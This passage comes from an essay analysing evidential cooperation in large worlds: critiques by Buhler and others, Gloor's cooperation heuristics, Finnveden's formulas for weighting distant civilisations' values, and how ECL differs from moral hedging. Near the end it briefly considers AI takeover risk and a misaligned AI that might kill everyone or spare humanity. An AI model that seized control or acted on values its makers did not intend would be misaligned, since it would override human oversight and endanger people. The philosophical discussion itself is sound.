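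Buhler's two arguments are also in tension. If correlation usually comes from a shared origin, most of our cooperators resemble humans, and their values probably fall within the range we see among humans. He claims that correlated agents either roughly share one's values or have values that one can hardly predict. This omits human-like agents whose values are different but familiar. He could reply that correlation depends on conditions too specific to support this inference. But small accidents, such as someone's mood or what they had for lunch, presumably break correlations regardless of values, so they give no reason to expect a distribution of values very different from the human one.

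He is more convincing about the danger of doing harm. At Finnveden's 10%, the hundredfold favour counted for 10 against 1. If it has only a 20% chance of working and otherwise does nothing, it counts for 2 and is still worth doing. If there is also a 15% chance that it sets those values back by as much as it was meant to advance them, it counts for 0.5 and is no longer worth doing. The less we know about what other agents want, the more we should restrict ourselves to favours that require little sacrifice and are unlikely to backfire.

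Gloor's proposal goes in that direction. He thinks humans should give up on computing the compromise and follow "cooperation heuristics", simple rules that approximate it. One of his examples is to help other cooperators' values when the benefit is considerable and the cost low, and to avoid harming them for small gains. For anything more ambitious he suggests a procedure that uses only value systems found on Earth. A person would:

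- weight each value system by the number and influence of its supporters who take ECL seriously, then even out the weights to allow for historical accident, perhaps with surveys of moral intuitions;
- ask the supporters what they would most like to see done, and adjust the resulting projects so that they do less harm to one another;
- work on whatever she is best placed to do compared with other people on Earth who are interested in ECL;
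- set aside some time for value systems she knows less well, for instance an hour a month on one picked at random.

We don't necessarily lose much by leaving out unfamiliar aliens. If people here cooperate with the values they know, that is evidence that agents elsewhere do too, and some of those agents will know values like ours. This is a reasonable answer to Buhler's second condition, since it replaces speculation about distant minds with conversations anyone can have. But it assumes that the range of values on Earth is some evidence of the range among our cooperators, which Gloor doesn't prove.

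Gloor worries more about self-deception than about ignorance. He uses "superrationalizing" to mean believing that one follows a certain heuristic while actually following another. Suppose the most popular projects happen to benefit a person's own values. She decides that it is good enough to follow a crude heuristic of supporting whatever helps many value systems, and she expects the other cooperators to be equally crude. But she accepted this heuristic because it suited her. People whose values the popular projects neglect don't have that reason, so her choice is poor evidence about theirs. Gloor hopes that honest mistakes will at least be as likely to favour one value system as another. He also concedes that it isn't obvious that the procedure still produces gains once we allow for everything that could go wrong, and Buhler quotes him expressing a similar doubt to support the sceptical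 case.

### Committing before knowing the details

Cooperators in different places have different options, so it's often unclear what would count as making the same choice. The FAQ, written by Nguyen and Aldred, mentions unpublished work arguing that this problem alone makes ECL irrelevant. They disagree, mainly because they are optimistic about a more abstract choice, in which an agent commits to doing her best, from now on, to benefit the combined values of the agents she cooperates with. They hope that this commitment is natural enough for many different agents to think of it, that agents are able to make it, and that all of them are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it.

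If all this is true, a person doesn't need to know what anyone values before she commits. Her commitment is evidence that others commit too, and each can work out the details later with better information. The proposal also helps with the problem of correlation, because two agents with different goals and options are more alike when considering a general policy than when considering a particular project.

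One commenter on the FAQ calls this claim a "huge crux" and counts it as a point in ECL's favour, but remains unconvinced because sincerely intending to do something doesn't ensure that one's future self will do it. Years later, he might be able to take an action that is much better for a broad range of values than for his own. By then he would know whether his earlier commitment controls what he does. If it doesn't, and he decides on the spot, his choice is evidence about agents who face that sort of concrete situation. It is no longer evidence about whether agents made the general commitment years before, so he loses the advantage of choosing abstractly.

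He could try to bind himself less directly, for instance by spending time in communities with different values until he comes to share some of them. But he would be wary of changing his values because of an argument he might later reject, since he couldn't arrange for the old ones to return if he did. The details of such a plan would also be peculiar to him. The more specific his decision becomes, the less it resembles the decisions of distant agents, and Nguyen and Aldred's argument depends on that resemblance.

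Another commenter thinks that reasoning about ECL could itself break a correlation. If two agents were alike until one of them took up ECL, her new way of deciding may no longer be evidence about the other. She would need reason to think that the other agent is reasoning the same way, including about correlation. The general commitment has the same requirement, and the FAQ offers more optimism than argument that it is met. Its critic doesn't show that the requirement fails, and says that the claim "isn't totally implausible".

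## How the compromise differs from moral hedging, and which decisions it changes

Most people already care a little about values other than their own, so the practical question is how much ECL adds to that concern. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tries to work this out by comparing a benefit to our own values with a larger benefit to the values of a random distant civilisation, first without ECL and then with it.

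### What ECL adds to the concern we already have

Suppose the civilisations are numbered 1 to N. Our value overlap with civilisation i, v(i), is how much we care about a benefit to its values as a fraction of how much we care about an equal benefit to our own. The average of v(i) is f. Suppose we can either benefit our own values by x or benefit a random civilisation's values by 1. Without ECL, the first option is worth x to us and the second is worth f.

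Now let c(i) be our acausal influence over civilisation i, here the probability that its choice follows ours. If we benefit our own values by x, each civilisation becomes more likely by c(i) to benefit its own values by x, which is worth x × v(i) to us. If we benefit a random civilisation, each becomes more likely by c(i) to do the same, which is worth f to us. With many civilisations, what we do directly hardly matters, and the two options are worth

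x × Σ c(i)v(i) and f × Σ c(i).

So a benefit to a random civilisation counts for f × Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i) of an equal benefit to our own values. Finnveden simplifies this with two averages. Let a be our average influence over civilisations when we weight each by its overlap with us, and b the average when we weight each by its lack of overlap, 1 − v(i). Then Σ c(i)v(i) = N × f × a, and Σ c(i) = N × (f × a + (1 − f) × b). Substituting these gives

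weight with ECL = f + (1 − f) × (b/a).

Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations, of which 200 fully share our values and 800 don't share them at all. Our choice raises the probability we assign to a civilisation choosing the same way, by 3 percentage points in the first group and 1 in the second. If we favour ourselves, we can expect 6 more civilisations with our values to do likewise, for a total of 6x. We can also expect 8 more from the second group to favour themselves, which is worth nothing to us. If we help a random civilisation, we can expect 14 more civilisations to do that, and a fifth of their help goes to our values, for a total of 2.8. Helping is better if x is below 2.8/6, or about 0.47. Without ECL the threshold was 0.2.

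Finnveden's guess for f reflects his uncertainty about which values he will end up with. He gives a one-third chance to fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, which he guesses a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would share. Otherwise he expects complex values, on which he would care about benefits to those civilisations 10% as much as benefits to his own. Weighted by probability, the two cases give an f of about 18%. For b/a he feels "pretty clueless" and picks one third. The first row below uses his guesses, and the others vary them.

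| f | b/a | Weight without ECL | Weight with ECL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1/3 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 34 times |
| 18% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.1 times |

The multiplier is largest for people who initially cared least. Even so, the person in the third row ends up giving other civilisations less weight than the person in the first, so a large multiplier doesn't imply a large final weight. The last row is closer to what DiGiovanni would expect, since he thinks we may correlate far less with agents who don't share our values.

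Finnveden calls his numbers "terrible" and suspects that more thought would lead him to an increase of between 1.5 and 10 times. Under the formula, if f is 18%, an increase of 1.5 times requires b/a to be about 0.11. An increase of 10 times at that f would require us to have more influence over civilisations with other values than over those with ours, because equal influence raises the weight only to 1. Without that greater influence, f would have to be 10% or less.

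In the calculation, he also assumes that other civilisations face a choice like ours, with a similar x, which he considers "a bit shaky". He leaves out civilisations run by misaligned AI, whose values differ greatly from what its makers intended. He thinks these are probably not much more numerous than evolved civilisations and that there is less reason to think our choices correlate with theirs, so including them shouldn't more than double the value of helping.

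### Credence and commonness

Finnveden's f already includes his moral uncertainty, since he averaged over two views about what he might end up valuing, so the factor of 2.5 is what ECL adds to moral hedging. Someone could still object that a careful hedger doesn't need this addition. This objection is a reconstruction, since neither Buhler nor DiGiovanni rests his scepticism on it. A reflective person doubts her own moral views and gives some weight to alternatives she finds plausible, which are probably the ones many other reflective agents hold. Her hedge would then cover roughly the same values as the compromise, in roughly the same proportions.

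A moral hedger weights each moral theory by her credence in it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as a default rule. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an option measures how strong the reasons for choosing that option are if the theory is true. The hedger multiplies each theory's score by her credence in the theory and adds up the results. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) explains that proponents of the rule argue by analogy: if we should maximise expected utility when unsure of the facts, we should do the corresponding thing when unsure about morality. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest choosing what a parliament would choose if each theory had delegates in proportion to one's credence in it.

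ECL would instead give each view delegates according to how many cooperators hold it and how strongly their choices correlate with ours, even if we were sure the view was mistaken. Someone who is certain of her own values has nothing to hedge against, but her certainty doesn't change what her cooperators want or how they decide.

Moral hedging can also give weight to a moral view when ECL gives it none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of diet, which may depend on how a person deals with uncertainty about the moral status of animals. If she stops eating meat because animals might matter, she would still have that reason if she learned that no one exists beyond Earth, whereas ECL would then give her no reasons.

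The objector might reply that the commonness of a moral view is evidence for it, so a well-informed hedger's credences would follow the distribution of views among cooperators. MacAskill and colleagues set aside the question of how much disagreement should change our moral beliefs, and it could be quite a lot. But this reply only works for someone who thinks that distant agents are good judges of moral truth, not for someone who regards her values simply as what she cares about. There is also no reason for credence to depend on how closely other agents' decisions correlate with one's own. If a hedger learned that the supporters of some view make decisions very differently from her, ECL would give their view less weight, but her credence in it could stay the same.

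In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works through a case in which nobody has any moral doubts. The universe contains many agents who want only paperclips and equally many who want only staples. Paperclip makers can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while staple makers pay $6 for either. If an agent cooperates, this raises the probability she should assign to others of her own kind cooperating by 20 percentage points, and to agents of the other kind cooperating by 10. Suppose a deal asks each paperclip maker to give up one paperclip to make six staples, and each staple maker to give up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips. For each pair of agents, one of each kind, a paperclip maker who accepts can expect to lose 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 paperclips and gain 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. A staple maker can expect to lose 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 staples and gain 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Both should accept, although each is certain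 that the other's product is worthless.

In general, if either side can adjust how much it contributes, a deal that both sides want exists when

(relative influence of A) × (relative influence of B) × (leverage of A) × (leverage of B) > 1.

Relative influence is an agent's influence over the other kind divided by her influence over her own kind. Leverage is how much she gives the other side per unit of her own values that she gives up. Here the product of both sides' relative influences and leverages is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5. If both relative influences were one third, the combined leverage would have to exceed 9 for the product to exceed 1. If both were 0.02, it would have to exceed 2,500, and few opportunities are that lopsided.

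Changing the units in which we count paperclips or staples leaves the product the same, so nobody has to decide how many staples are worth as much as a paperclip. A hedger who maximises expected choiceworthiness does need some such exchange rate between moral theories. (The parties still need a rule, such as the Nash solution, for choosing among the acceptable deals.)

### Two projects

The difference in weights matters only if it changes which option ranks first. Suppose there are two moral views, A and B, measured on a common scale. A hedger is 90% confident in A and 10% confident in B. A second person is certain of A but accepts ECL. She has equal numbers of cooperators who hold A and who hold B, but one third as much influence over the B-holders as over the A-holders, so she gives A a weight of 0.75 and B 0.25.

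Project one is worth 1 by A's standards and 0 by B's. Project two is worth 0.85 by A's standards and 0.8 by B's. In the last column, project two is worth 0.95 by A's standards instead of 0.85.

| | Project one | Project two | Project two with 0.95 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger | 0.90 | 0.845 | 0.935 |
| Cooperator | 0.75 | 0.8375 | 0.9125 |

The hedger chooses project one and the cooperator chooses project two. Project two gives up 0.15 of A to gain 0.8 of B, so it is worth choosing when B's weight is more than about 19% of A's (0.15/0.8). The hedger gives B 11% of A's weight, and the cooperator gives it 33%. In the changed version the threshold is only about 6%, so both choose project two and ECL makes no difference. More generally, they disagree when project two is worth between about 0.73 and 0.91 by the standards of A, while both reject it below that range and choose it above.

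At Finnveden's minimum weight of 10% for people with different values, the cooperator would choose project one as well. But a person can both hedge and cooperate. Suppose half of her cooperators share her 90–10 mixture of A and B, and the other half have the reverse mixture and face the same choice with A and B swapped. When people like her switch to project two, her mixed values lose 0.9 × 0.15 and gain 0.1 × 0.8, a net loss of 0.055. When people with the reverse mixture switch, her values gain 0.9 × 0.8 and lose 0.1 × 0.15, a net gain of 0.705. She has a tenth as much influence over them, which reduces the gain to 0.0705, but that still exceeds the loss. She should therefore choose project two, although neither hedging nor a 10% influence ratio would have been enough alone. ECL can thus still change the decisions of someone who already hedges.

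### The decisions at stake

We don't have scores for real choices, so the sizes below are Finnveden's guesses. He says he isn't particularly confident in any of his claims about what ECL implies. The right-hand column lists other reasons to make the same choices.

| Change in priorities | Size of the change | Reasons apart from ECL |
|---|---|---|
| Spend less on zero-sum promotion of one's own values | Not estimated; little current relevance | Avoiding waste and conflict |
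| Upside-focused and downside-focused people help each other | Each gives the other's values at least 10% of the weight of their own | Ordinary cooperation, moral hedging |
| Work less on extinction risks other than AI | Less than twofold | Some existing concern for alien values |
| Work less on preventing AI takeover | Less than twofold | Some existing concern for what the AI values |
| Make misaligned AI treat distant civilisations better | 1.5 to 10 times as valuable | Existing concern for aliens, fewer conflicts involving Earth |
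| Work more on reducing suffering | 5 times as valuable under certain assumptions | Believing that suffering matters most |

The zero-sum case applies Oesterheld's reasoning against moral advocacy to factions that could work on a shared goal, such as preventing extinction, instead of competing for influence. Finnveden doesn't think this changes much at present, because the competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, doesn't look to him like a struggle between universe-wide values. The argument would matter more to someone devoted to spreading hedonistic utilitarianism.

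People focused on creating good futures and people focused on preventing suffering have more to change. Finnveden's advice to them is close to Gloor's heuristic of helping others when it benefits them a lot and sacrifices little, which Gloor calls "a great decision rule" even for people who reject ECL. ECL's distinctive contribution is a reason to do favours that will never be returned. At a weight of 10%, a favour that is worth 12 to the other group and sets your own goals back by 1 is worth doing even if they never learn who did it, whereas someone who cooperated only to build goodwill would refuse.

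The argument for giving less priority to preventing extinction under ECL is that aliens would eventually settle some of the space that humanity left empty. Finnveden's rough ceiling for the priority of alien values is half that of our own, so at least half the loss would remain even if aliens were certain to take our place. He also estimates that aliens would never reach about a third of the space that humanity could reach first, and guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that intelligence wouldn't evolve again on Earth. In expectation, about a ninth of the space would therefore stay empty. If we use the earlier weights of 0.18 and 0.45 for whoever settles the rest, preventing extinction is worth 1 − 0.18 × 8/9 = 0.84 without ECL and 1 − 0.45 × 8/9 = 0.60 with it. This fall of a little under 30% is small next to the uncertainty in most estimates of extinction risk.

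AI takeover gets a similar discount, because the AI would at least pursue values that some distant AIs may share. The discount applies only if our choices correlate with theirs, and only to AIs that have universe-wide values and are sympathetic to ECL. For people who prioritize the far future, these two risks compete mainly with each other. If both become somewhat less important, the choice between them changes less than either figure alone suggests.

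The most promising entry is the one about misaligned AI and distant civilisations. The work could include avoiding spiteful AI, avoiding AI that is unwilling to compromise, and preventing AI from making rash early commitments. But the multiplier of 1.5 to 10 applies to the work's value before considering ECL, which Finnveden doesn't estimate. Without that estimate, someone can't tell whether ECL changes her plans. Suppose she thinks that, before considering ECL, the work is worth 1% as much per hour as her current project. Multiplying that by 2.5 makes it worth 2.5% as much, so she should keep her current project. If she thinks it is worth half as much, the same multiplier makes it the better option.

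How common a value is among cooperators makes ECL differ most from hedging when the value is reducing suffering. Some people think that a good future has to satisfy complicated and peculiarly human values, whereas a future can be bad simply because it contains suffering. Many more aliens might then share their concern about suffering than share their idea of a good future. In Finnveden's example, ten times as many do, but they correlate with us half as strongly on average, so work on suffering becomes five times as valuable. A person could be equally confident that suffering is bad and that her idea of a good future is right, in which case her credences would give her no reason to make this shift. However, Finnveden has thought about this implication less than any of the others, and the fivefold figure only illustrates the calculation. If only twice as many aliens shared the concern about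 suffering, the halved correlation would cancel the advantage.

He gives no size for influencing how future agents approach ECL, which was also on Oesterheld's original list. He thinks most questions about what humanity should eventually do for distant values can wait, because later generations will know more about those values. AI may be an exception. According to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, the main practical implication of ECL is to make advanced AI cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not the AI shares human values. Finnveden suggests that a misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL might leave humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone, provided some distant agents care specifically about preserving civilisations like ours. Moral hedging by humans wouldn't produce that result. But even someone who rejects ECL could have a reason to want such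 an AI to accept it, because people on Earth would benefit causally.
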